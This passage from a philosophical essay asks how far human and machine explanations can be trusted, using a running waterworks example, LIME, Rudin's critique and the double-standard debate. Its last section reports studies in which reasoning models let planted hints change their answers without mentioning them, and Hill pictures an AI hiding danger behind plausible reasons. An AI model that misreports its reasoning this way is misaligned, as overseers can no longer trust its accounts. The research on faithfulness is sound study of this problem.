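Ana's example shows how much misreporting is compatible with claim 2. As before, suppose a sound Ben gives a good explanation 80% of the time and an unsound Ben 20% of the time, but only when they report the reasons they acted on. When they rationalise, suppose each gives a good explanation half the time. If half of all explanations are rationalisations, a sound Ben gives a good one 65% of the time and an unsound Ben 35% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and a good explanation raises Ana's confidence from 0.70 to 0.81 instead of 0.90. If two-thirds were rationalisations, the ratio would fall to 1.5, the same as for a single right decision.

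### What a rationalisation reveals

That calculation assumes that rationalisations carry no information about Ben's beliefs, which is probably too pessimistic. To invent a reason for stopping pump 7, he has to draw on what he believes about pumps. If he thinks that bearings seize above 60 degrees, he may well say so even if the bearing played no part in his decision. Ana would misunderstand why he stopped this pump, but she would still learn that he holds a mistaken rule, which he may apply when he does consider temperature.

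The same point follows from Mercier and Sperber's account of reasons as justifications. Ben will offer a reason he expects Ana to accept, so even an invented one shows her what he considers a respectable reason for stopping a pump. If it is absurd, she learns a good deal about his judgment.

Ana learns less from a good rationalisation. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, outsiders gave much the same answers as the people who had made the judgements, so those answers mostly revealed what everybody believed. If anyone at the waterworks would mention a hot bearing, Ben's mention of one shows that he isn't a complete beginner, but not that he is better than his colleagues. He may also mention it because he knows Ana cares about bearings. Even if he sincerely accepts the rule about 90 degrees, he may not follow it when he is uneasy about a pump.

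Follow-up questions help with the first two problems, because Ben can borrow a standard reason but needs his own beliefs to apply it to new cases. They don't help much with the third, because he can describe a sensible rule in detail without following it.

### Reasons as commitments

Ben might start to follow the rule because he has stated it. Philosophers including Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that when we attribute beliefs and reasons to ourselves, we often commit ourselves to living up to them. In this form of *mindshaping*, stating a reason leads the speaker to think and act in line with it afterwards. Peters, who argues that AI systems lack this feature, describes how it works in people. In Ben's case, the steps are as follows.

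1. Ben tells Ana that he is stopping pump 7 because its bearing is above 90 degrees.
2. He thereby takes on the role of someone who believes that these bearings aren't safe above 90. Ana can now expect him to say the same if she asks again, and to act on it.
3. If he leaves another pump running at 95, or stops one at 70 without a further reason, she can criticise him for being inconsistent. People learn as they grow up to avoid such criticism by making their words and actions match.
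4. At the next pump, he compares what he feels like doing with what he told her, and follows the stated rule.

If Ben's explanation of why he stopped pump 7 was false, it is still false. But the rule he stated becomes a better description of how he makes later decisions, because he is now using it. His explanation works more like a promise than a report, and Ana can rely on it without knowing what he was thinking before he gave it.

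Peters cites two experiments as evidence. In one, people explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected, and they tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In the other, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement and then misled some of them about which side they had taken. Many accepted the false answer and defended it. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

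The Singapore study also found that people's preferences moved towards whichever option they had explained choosing, but the change lasted only minutes and had disappeared when the researchers tested them again days or weeks later. So giving reasons can affect later choices, at least briefly.

These experiments also leave a gap in the argument, because they show people repeating a choice they had defended, whereas Ana needs Ben to apply a reason to new pumps. Participants may not have felt committed, either. They may have concluded that they must like the face because they thought they had chosen it, or changed their minds and then forgotten their first choice, as Grassi and colleagues suggest. A better test would have engineers explain a decision and then decide new cases a month later, with only half of them told that a colleague would compare their explanation with their later decisions.

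Peters also argues from everyday life. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, people criticise her rather than just revising their theory of how she decides. Since we don't hear such criticism all the time, Peters infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. The criticism is good evidence that we treat reasons as commitments, but its rarity is weaker evidence that we keep them, because it would also be rare if hardly anyone checked.

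Mindshaping depends on somebody being able to check, and on Ben minding if they do. It will probably fail in at least three situations:

- **Nobody is watching.** If Ben works alone at night and nobody sees which pumps he stops, only his own wish to be consistent holds him to the rule.
- **Nobody remembers.** Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which a persuasive student changed other students' minds about busing children to integrate schools. Most students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and on average they then recalled having opposed it all along, even though they knew that the researchers had their original answers. Ben could likewise change his rule without noticing, and Ana may not remember it either.
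- **Inconsistency costs nothing.** If Ben is Ana's boss, or the rota gives her no other partner, he can ignore her criticism.

Ben may also break his commitment through weakness of will, as Peters accepts, or because an influence he doesn't know about makes one bearing feel hotter than another. A vague reason such as "it doesn't sound right" hardly commits him to anything.

Even when mindshaping works, it makes Ben more predictable but doesn't necessarily improve his judgment. If he has told everyone that bearings seize above 60 degrees, he may keep stopping healthy pumps to avoid looking inconsistent. Knowing his rule still helps Ana, because she can check it against the manual and argue with him before he applies it again.

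### Records and reviewers

The waterworks can make such commitments harder to escape by logging every shutdown and the reason for it. More broadly, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose argument Peters summarises, points out that people usually make important decisions under shared norms and checks, such as those of a court, which may compensate for the limits of individual minds. An appeal court can overturn a judge's decision and peer reviewers can reject a scientist's argument, even if neither the judge nor the scientist knows their own real reasons.

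Ana can also use a log to find influences that Ben can't report. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting shoppers' choices, though no shopper could have told them about it. Similarly, Ana might see in the log that Ben stops one make of pump at 80 degrees and every other make at 90. She could then ask him about the difference, and he might realise that last winter's burst still bothers him.

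Reviewers who only read Ben's reasons are less likely to find this out. They may well be stricter about his reasons than he is, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, and so catch a bad rule. But they will probably accept a plausible reason that wasn't the real one, because they share his ideas about what is plausible. Studies of bystanders show the same problem. People are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present, but participants in the experiments denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted no influence, so they would have accepted the participants' explanations.

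Institutions can also pass on their own errors. Peters notes that professionals may absorb stereotypes and discriminatory habits along with the norms of their field. Reviewers with the same training might see nothing wrong with them.

Maclure's argument also supports trust in an institution's decisions, which is somewhat different from trust in a person's explanations. If a second engineer checks every shutdown, Ana can rely on the waterworks to make good decisions even if she doesn't know how Ben thinks. That helps them keep working together, but it doesn't show that his explanations reveal his belief system. They become better evidence about him only if someone compares them with what he does.

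### What remains of claim 2

Claim 2 is still true of people in a weaker form. Ana can learn from Ben's explanation which rules he knows and is willing to defend. If he has weighed a few considerations deliberately, she can also learn roughly how much each mattered to him. But even if he is honest, she can't assume he has told her everything that influenced him.

She should therefore treat his explanation partly as a prediction. If he says he stops these pumps at 90 degrees, she can write that down and see what he does when pump 3 reaches 85. If he stops it, she can ask what was different this time.

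## Is it a double standard to ask more explanation of machines than of people?

The monitoring program at the waterworks recommends shutting down pump 7, and Ana asks the company that sells it why. Suppose the company answers that nobody can say. The program learned to predict failures from years of sensor readings, no engineer wrote its rules, and people can't trace its recommendations to reasons they would understand. This makes it an *opaque system*, and Ana doesn't want to use it.

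The company might reply that she is applying a double standard if she rejects the program because nobody can explain its recommendations. Ben can't tell her everything that influences his decisions either, and some of the reasons he sincerely gives are wrong, yet she leaves him in charge of half the pumps.

### Do people ask more of machines?

People seem to ask more of machines, at least in surveys. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments on this, each with about 200 online participants. According to its supplement, participants in the first read about a car thief whose prison sentence depended on his risk of reoffending. Half read that a judge had assessed the risk, and half that an algorithm had. They then rated how much they agreed with three statements, such as that the judge (or algorithm) should have to explain exactly how it weighed the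 information. The other two experiments did the same for video job interviews and medical scans.

Participants demanded more explanation from the algorithm than from the person in all three fields, by 0.59 standard deviations for the judge, 0.73 for the recruiter and 0.36 for the radiologist. But they expected people to explain themselves too, and their average demands on the human decision-makers were well above the midpoint of the scale. Participants were also judging as outsiders, so the results may not hold for someone who works with the radiologist every day.

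### Thinking we understand each other

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand less explanation from human decision-makers partly because they think they already understand them. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they understand a mechanical device or a public policy, and realise this only when they try to explain how it works. They call this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

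The researchers ran three more experiments, with about 400 people each, to look for the same illusion about decisions. Some participants rated how well they understood the way a judge, recruiter or radiologist makes a decision, and others rated their understanding of an algorithm that does the same job. Half of each group first had to explain the process in detail. The table shows the average ratings, along with the demands for explanation from the earlier experiments. All are on a scale from 1 to 7, and the first number in each pair is for the person.

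| Decision | Demand for explanation (person / algorithm) | Claimed understanding, before explaining | Claimed understanding, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.17 / 5.79 | 5.35 / 3.96 | 3.22 / 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 4.73 / 5.66 | 5.92 / 4.15 | 3.74 / 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 5.43 / 5.77 | 4.69 / 3.17 | 2.94 / 2.61 |

Participants who hadn't tried to explain the decisions claimed to understand the person much better than the algorithm, by roughly one standard deviation in each field. Among those who had tried, the gap was much smaller, though still noticeable for recruiters. Participants knew little about how either decision-maker worked, but they had overestimated their understanding of the people more.

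Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because we imagine how we would make the decision and assume other people do the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group claimed a better understanding of how a judge does it (4.64 against 3.76), but not of how an algorithm does it (3.96 against 3.99). In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist claimed to understand the radiologist less well (3.25 against 4.17). Writing about how they differed from an algorithm did not clearly change how well they claimed to understand the algorithm.

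In a last experiment, researchers asked 300 people how much they would trust a decision to reject their own job application. The participants trusted a recruiter more than an algorithm, by 4.05 to 2.88. The researchers estimated that the difference in claimed understanding accounted for 0.44 points of this roughly 1.2-point gap, so most of the gap had some other source.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about medical decisions in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants wrongly believed they understood how doctors decide, so they thought they understood doctors better than algorithms. This made them less willing to use the algorithms. According to a poster on an earlier version of the work (Cadario, 2020), trying to explain how a doctor checks skin scans for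 cancer lowered people's claimed understanding from 5.08 to 4.52 out of 7. For an algorithm, it fell only from 3.99 to 3.83.

Brief explanations made people more willing to use the algorithm. In one of Cadario's experiments, a short visual explanation reduced the gap between people's willingness to use a doctor and their willingness to use an algorithm from 0.57 points to almost nothing, and in another from 1.08 to 0.58. The researchers also ran Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. People clicked on 6.4% of the advertisements that said the app compares the shape, size and colour of moles, and on 3.3% of those that said only that it checks moles.

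Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. The company could exploit this by adding a "Why?" button to the program, because Ana might feel she understands the program even if she never presses the button.

These studies don't fully explain the double standard. Bonezzi and colleagues measured demands for explanation in one set of experiments and the illusion of understanding in another, so they didn't show that people who have the illusion demand less explanation. People might ask for more explanation from algorithms because algorithms are new, or because they suspect the companies that sell them.

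Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the result might well be different. The algorithms in these studies were faceless, whereas a chatbot replies in ordinary sentences and can seem like a person. If we think we understand whatever seems similar to us, we should overestimate our understanding of chatbots too, and may demand less explanation from them than from older programs. A survey in *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should reason more like people, suggests that the demand is still strong. Asked about self-driving cars and the allocation of donated kidneys, over half the participants rated truthful explanations of how the AI actually made its decisions as essential or very desirable. But the survey covered only machines, so it doesn't show whether people would ask less of a human driver or surgeon.

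### The argument for equal demands

Even if people do ask for more explanation from machines than from each other, they might be right to. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that this higher standard is unjustified.

1. Human decision-makers are at least as opaque as machines.
2. If people and machines are equally opaque, we should demand equal explanations from them.
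3. So we aren't justified in demanding more from machines.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise mainly with evidence that people are often mistaken about their own reasons. They also quote a researcher who thinks lending decisions depend largely on the first few seconds of a meeting and how much the lender likes the applicant. A lender can give reasons for a refusal, but these don't reveal the mental processes that led to it.

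They agree that some machines are hard to understand. Programmers used to write a program's rules by hand, so it could do only what its design allowed for. A deep learning system is a large network of simple connected units that develops its own method during training by adjusting the strength of the connections. Neither its developer nor its operator knows in advance what rules it will apply to a new case. But they say the human brain is largely a black box too.

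For the second premise, Zerilli and colleagues point to the explanations people normally accept. Someone may spend months deciding whether to buy a house, then explain the choice in a few sentences that name the most important factor. They think official decisions, such as whether to fluoridate a town's water or grant a prisoner parole, have the same basic structure. A longer and more technical explanation would often be less useful.

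Some proposals for regulating machines ask for much more. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, for example, proposed in draft guidelines that overseers should have access to a system's logic and rules if possible. Zerilli and colleagues would rather have explanations like those people give each other. They describe the difference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances", which are ways of explaining and predicting what something does. Applied to the monitoring program, they are:

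- **The physical stance.** Currents in the computer's circuits caused the words "stop pump 7" to appear on the screen.
- **The design stance.** The program combines readings from six sensors and recommends a shutdown when the result exceeds a limit.
- **The intentional stance.** The program "believes" that the bearing is about to seize and "wants" to save the shaft.

An explanation from the intentional stance treats the system as if it were a rational agent, whatever is going on inside it. Ben's explanations are of this kind. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, for machines too, we should generally prefer this kind of explanation to explanations of their inner workings.

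Their conclusion supports the company less than it may seem to, because they think people should have a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. They disagree with other reformers only about what form it should take. Ben may not know everything that influenced him, but he gives Ana a reason she can check and question. The company hasn't given her such a reason, so she can reject its answer without holding the program to a higher standard than Ben.

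### When a design explanation is needed

The company might now offer the kind of reason Ben gives. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that even this isn't always enough, and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard.

The first is a malfunction. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description leaves out what engineers most need to know, that a single faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft. To learn that, they need to look at the design.

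We sometimes need a design explanation for people as well. Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss a patient with a neurological disorder that makes her swear at people involuntarily. It would be misleading to explain her behaviour by saying she wants to insult them, and her condition explains it better. So we may seem to hold people and machines to the same standard after all.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that people and machines still differ in two ways. We can often inspect an algorithm's design, but we don't know enough about the brain to do the same for Ben. We can also change an algorithm's design much more easily, which makes us more responsible for what it does. All sides agree that decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made, so if machines can be made more transparent than people, we should by default ask more of them. This argument counts mainly against premise 2,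 because on this view our demands should depend on what we can find out and control, as well as on how opaque the decision-maker is. It also casts doubt on premise 1, since it implies that machines can be less opaque than people at the level of design.

The crash shows that engineers need design explanations, but it is weaker evidence that Ana should ask for them. An investigator has to find the fault and stop it happening again, while Ana has to decide whether to stop a pump. She could also discover a dependence on one sensor without leaving the intentional stance, by asking what the "belief" was based on. Ben would answer the same question by showing her his thermometer.

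The example also involves a system with a fairly simple design fault. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with deep learning, where the builders may know a system's architecture exactly and still not know why it recommended stopping pump 7. Looking inside a machine helps only if we can understand what we find. The point about responsibility is stronger, because it holds even for a program that is hard to understand. The waterworks chose to install the program and can have it tested, changed or removed.

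Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another possible reason for asking more of machines, but don't develop it. People's right to privacy protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency. Ana may not read Ben's messages to find out whether his brother-in-law needs the work, and she would offend him by asking about it every morning. As far as anyone knows, the monitoring program has no privacy to invade. Ana can therefore question it more thoroughly than she can question Ben, even if she doesn't think it has more to explain.

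### Programs without reasons

In the second kind of situation, a machine works properly but can't be explained from the intentional stance. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that, for Dennett, attributing a belief to a system is justified only if it helps us predict what the system will do, beyond what we could predict from the other stances.

The monitoring program might not meet this condition. Suppose it recommends a shutdown whenever 300 readings form a pattern that engineers have no name for. The company could say that the program "believes pump 7 is failing", but it could say that about every pump the program recommends stopping. Ana would learn nothing from this about what the program will recommend for pump 3, whereas Ben's explanation that these bearings seize above 90 degrees helps her predict what he will recommend for it.

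This argument is an objection to premise 1. The inner workings of Ben and the program may both be opaque, but Ana can usually attribute beliefs and aims to Ben that help her predict what he will do. Zerilli and colleagues say only that we "may be able to obtain" explanations of this kind from AI systems, so both sides could accept that some programs provide them and others don't. A language model will readily produce reasons in this form, but attributing those reasons to it may not help anyone predict what it will do.

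### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if people and machines are equally opaque, it isn't a double standard to ask more explanation of machines, because their hidden processes may not be equally dangerous. Human thinking evolved slowly and in similar environments, so its hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals, so we have less idea what their hidden processes might lead them to do.

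Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers who worry that AI could destroy humanity. An AI told to make paper clips might follow its instructions in some strange way that turns the whole universe into paper clips. No human manager would choose that, however poorly he understood his own mind. It would be worse if the AI could also give plausible reasons for what it did, as people can, because the reasons would hide the danger.

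Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues argued that biased machines don't justify a higher standard, because people are biased too. They compared updating and maintaining software to the continuing education required of professionals. Hill accepts this as a good reply to the worry that machines will copy human racism. He is more worried that machines will produce new forms of racism and new ways to hide them, which nobody would know to look for.

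Hill is too generous in calling people's hidden processes safe. Ben's unease about one make of pump is a hidden process, and it could cut off the hospital's water. People have also made many catastrophic decisions without understanding their own motives. But Hill's argument only needs people's hidden processes to be safer than a machine's, and "familiar" might be a better word than "safe". Ana knows many of the ways people go wrong, but she has no similar knowledge of the program. People get tired, do favours for relatives and dislike admitting mistakes, and waterworks have rotas, audits and second signatures partly for these reasons.

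Hill's argument also applies to some machines much better than others. A program that does one job, hasn't changed for ten years and can only turn on a warning light is stable and not very dangerous. Hill says there might be no relevant difference between people and AI if all AI systems were of one kind, changed as slowly as we do and had become as predictable through long observation. He adds that we shouldn't entrust decisions to people who were as new, varied and possibly indifferent to human concerns as AI systems may be. He therefore denies that there is a double standard. In his view, we should judge people and machines alike by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and machines currently do worse.

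Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should instead be able to help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. We could ask the same of Ben. But a justification from the program, like the page Ben might find in the manual, would do little to help Ana decide whether to rely on its next recommendation without checking it.

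### Filling the gaps

Ana wants to know about the next recommendation, and what she can learn depends heavily on her background knowledge. When Ben says, "The bearing is at 95", he leaves out nearly everything he takes for granted. Ana assumes that he looked at pump 7 and not the one beside it, that he would have told her if stopping the pump would cut off the hospital, and that he would change his mind if someone had just fitted a new bearing. She can fill these gaps because she knows what people are like and what anyone who works with pumps is likely to know.

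If the program displays the same words, she learns less from them because she can't safely fill the gaps in the same way. The program may have no information about the hospital. Engineers usually open a pump's casing when something is already wrong, so the program may have learned that pumps tend to fail after someone opens their casing. In that case, fitting a new bearing could make the program more likely to recommend a shutdown.

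Ana may be right that Ben would mention the hospital, even if she can't say how he recognises a failing pump. She fills the gaps by imagining how she would think, and she would probably struggle to explain his method step by step, so she may well have the illusion of understanding that Bonezzi and colleagues found. But their experiments asked people how well they understood a process, and didn't test whether people could predict its results. To find out how far this kind of knowledge can be trusted, researchers would have to ask people to predict what a radiologist and an algorithm would each decide in new cases, including unusual ones, and compare the predictions with the decisions.

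Ana would surely get some things wrong about Ben. She would tend to miss the ways he differs from her and any influence that neither of them knows about. But a lifetime among people has very likely taught her something about how they behave.

Many people seem to want machines whose gaps they could fill in this way. Participants in the survey in *Position* ranked combinations of features an AI might have. Their top two choices were easy to understand and designed to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would. Their third choice was easy to understand and could be modified, but reasoned like a machine. However, the AI with human reasoning was also described as accurately reporting how it reached its decisions, so some participants may have chosen it for its honesty.

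### One standard or two

Ana asks the program for more explanation than she asks of Ben, but she can require the same confidence before relying on either. Whether she has a double standard depends on which of these we count as her standard. In the earlier example, where a wrong decision lost her 4 and a right one gained her 1, she should work with Ben only if she is at least two-thirds confident that his beliefs are sound. She can use the same threshold for the program and the rules it has learned.

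Suppose she is 70% confident in Ben before he explains anything, because he has the usual training and she knows what people with that training are like, but only 40% confident in the program. She can then rely on Ben straight away, but before relying on the program she needs evidence at least three times as likely with sound rules as with unsound ones. An explanation as informative as one of Ben's, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise her confidence in the program to 73%.

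But the program's explanations may be less informative. If the program would give a good explanation 80% of the time with sound rules and 50% of the time with unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. One good explanation would raise her confidence to 52%, and she would need three, each revealing something new, to reach 73%. She would be asking much more of the program than of Ben while holding both to the same threshold.

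With different background evidence, Ana could apply the same threshold and ask less of the program than of a person. If the company had tested it on thousands of pumps like hers and she was 95% confident in it, she would have no reason to ask for an explanation before relying on it, but she might still question a new engineer closely. If an update then changed the program's rules, some of that confidence would no longer be justified and she would have reason to ask again, whereas Ben rarely changes how he thinks about pumps so suddenly.

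If asking the program questions has no downside for Ana, she should sometimes question it when questioning Ben wouldn't be worth the trouble, even if she is equally confident in both. Sparing Ben's feelings and privacy is a good reason to ask him less, but not a reason to ask the program less.

Finally, a program's mistakes may do her more harm than Ben's. If the program controls every pump and one of its rules is wrong, it could stop several at once, whereas Ben's colleagues may not share his mistake. If the loss from a wrong decision rose from 4 to 6, she would need to be 86% confident instead of 67%. The same would be true of an engineer whose orders every other engineer had to follow.

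Most of the extra demand on machines can therefore come from applying one standard to different evidence, costs and stakes. Responsibility is harder to account for in this way. The waterworks has a duty to find out how its program works, partly because it can change the program, and it still has that duty after Ana becomes confident. But the same principle covers people, since the waterworks also has to answer for how it trains Ben.

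Zerilli and colleagues are right that we can't justify asking more of machines by imagining that people are transparent. But their second premise is false, because two equally opaque decision-makers can differ in how well we know their habits, how much harm they can do and how easily we can question them. Whether Ana should ask more of this program depends on what she knows about it, and she could ask too much or too little.

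What she asks also matters. If the program gave a short reason like Ben's, she still wouldn't know the things she can't take for granted about it. She would learn more by asking the company whether the program has any information about the hospital, which sensors it could lose without anyone noticing, and what it recommends just after someone has fitted a new bearing.

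## Does a machine's explanation show how it reached its decision?

Suppose the company adds a "Why?" button to the monitoring program. Ana presses it, and the screen shows a short list: "hot bearing, casing recently opened". Both are true of pump 7. But the monitoring program only turns readings into recommendations, so something else must have produced the list, and Ana needs to know how. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it states what actually produced the output. A list can be true and sensible and still have little to do with why the program recommended stopping the pump.

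Collaborators mostly see two kinds of machine explanation. One comes from a separate program that analyzes the program that made the decision from outside, and the other from a language model that writes out reasons for its own answers.

### A second program that imitates the first

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that can explain a single prediction by any program without looking inside the program.

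1. LIME describes the case in terms Ana can understand. Each reading can either stay as it is or change to a normal value.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case by changing random selections of readings.
3. It runs the monitoring program on every copy and records the risk of failure that the program gives.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real pump 7.
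5. It picks a few important readings and fits a simple formula that adds up a contribution from each. The best formula has the smallest total error, where each copy's error is its weight times (program's output − formula's output)².
6. It shows Ana the contributions.

To see what Ana would learn, suppose the program puts the risk at 90% if the bearing is hot and someone has opened the casing in the past month, and at 10% otherwise. Suppose also that each changed reading halves a copy's weight. Only two readings matter, so LIME can try every combination.

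| Change to pump 7's readings | Weight | Program's risk | Formula's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% | 81% |
| Casing not opened | 1/2 | 10% | 28% |
| Bearing at normal temperature | 1/2 | 10% | 28% |
| Both | 1/4 | 10% | −26% |

The best formula starts at −26% and adds 53 percentage points for each of the two readings. Ana learns from the formula that the program takes the opened casing into account, which she might never have guessed. But she would also wrongly conclude that a hot bearing raises the risk by 53 points on its own. It makes no difference unless someone has opened the casing.

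Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a program behaves in complicated ways even close to the case in question, a formula that only adds things up may not be able to describe it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user the result. In this example, the impossible risk of −26% would be a clear warning. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that producing a LIME explanation introduces further uncertainty. For instance, LIME chooses its copies at random, so a different set could produce a different list.

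Even an imperfect list can reveal a bad rule that a track record doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would probably have failed on messages from anywhere else. Like Ben when he stops the right pump because pumps always fail in threes, it reached correct answers for a bad reason.

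### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks we shouldn't use opaque systems with added explanations for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the program completely would do everything the program does, so the waterworks could use it instead of the program. If the explanation agrees with the program only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Ana can't tell when.

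By itself, this argument would also rule out Ben's explanations, because everything he says about his decisions is incomplete too, and Ana still learns from it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful, and aim only for one that is faithful for cases similar to the one it explains. But Ana wants to use the explanation for pump 7 to predict what the program will recommend for pump 3, which may not be similar enough.

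Rudin's second argument is that an explanation can match a program's outputs almost perfectly and still be wrong about their causes. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's predictions, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that the program depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, and according to Rudin, COMPAS quite possibly depends on race only through those correlations. If so, a formula that includes race would approximate COMPAS's predictions without showing how COMPAS makes them.

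LIME is less prone to this mistake because it changes the inputs itself. If it changed only a defendant's race and COMPAS ignored race, the prediction would stay the same, and LIME would assign race a contribution of about zero. ProPublica had to use data on real defendants, whose race, age and criminal record were correlated. So a good fit isn't enough to show how a model reached its decision, but this objection applies more strongly to some methods of explanation than to others.

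Rudin's remedy is to use programs that people can read in the first place. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where changing the method altered accuracy by at most 1% when the data stayed the same. Her team found errors in the data more easily because they could read the results, and fixing them improved the predictions much more than changing the method would have.

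She accepts that deep learning does much better on some tasks, such as recognising images. But her claim covers data made up of a limited number of meaningful measurements, and a waterworks has plenty of such data. In the example, the simple program fits in one sentence: stop the pump if the bearing is hot and someone has opened the casing in the past month. Before Ana asks for an explanation of the opaque program, she should ask whether the company has compared it with a simple one.

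### A language model's own account

Nobody has a short list of rules that could replace a language model. Suppose the waterworks tries out a language model that reads the sensor log and the engineers' notes, recommends what to do about each pump, and gives its reasons in ordinary sentences.

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the model writes its reasons before its answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*, the answer depends partly on those reasons. Reasons written after the answer can't have affected it. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, which users may or may not see, before a shorter final answer.

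A chain of thought may therefore be the more faithful of the two, but it may not mention everything that affected the answer, which also depends on the rest of what the model has read.

Ana may find it hard to keep this in mind. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people understand explanations of AI as they do explanations of each other, by assuming that something with beliefs and desires produced the behaviour. They cite a study in which even computer science students did this, and did it more when the explanation was in natural language. People also expect an explanation to hold in new cases. If the language model writes "the bearing is at 95, and these seize above 90", Ana will probably expect it to stop pump 3 at 95 as well.

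### Planting a hint

Researchers can check whether a model's reasons leave something out by adding an influence themselves. For example, they can add the line "Ben thinks pump 7 is failing" to the log and run the model with and without it. If the model recommends stopping the pump only when the line is present, the line changed the recommendation. If the model's reasons then mention only bearings and not Ben, they are unfaithful by this test.

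*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased questions in ways such as suggesting an answer or arranging the right answers in earlier examples in a pattern. The biases changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them, much as shoppers in the stocking experiment never mentioned position. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

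Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using the same six types of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, and another was that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the runs with written hints. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The second column of figures comes from a different method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

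| Model | Hint acknowledged (main judge) | Hint acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
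| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The models clearly differ, and their size explains little of the difference. But the figures depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Qwen3.5-27B is below average according to the main judge and close to perfect according to the second method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. So we can't conclude from these results that models have become more faithful since 2025.

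How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those from the professor and 35.5% of those about an answer they had supposedly given earlier. If the same is true at the waterworks, the model may be less likely to mention a colleague's opinion than an obvious irregularity in the log.

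Ana should ask to see the chain of thought as well as the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up study, found that in 55.4% of cases the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not.

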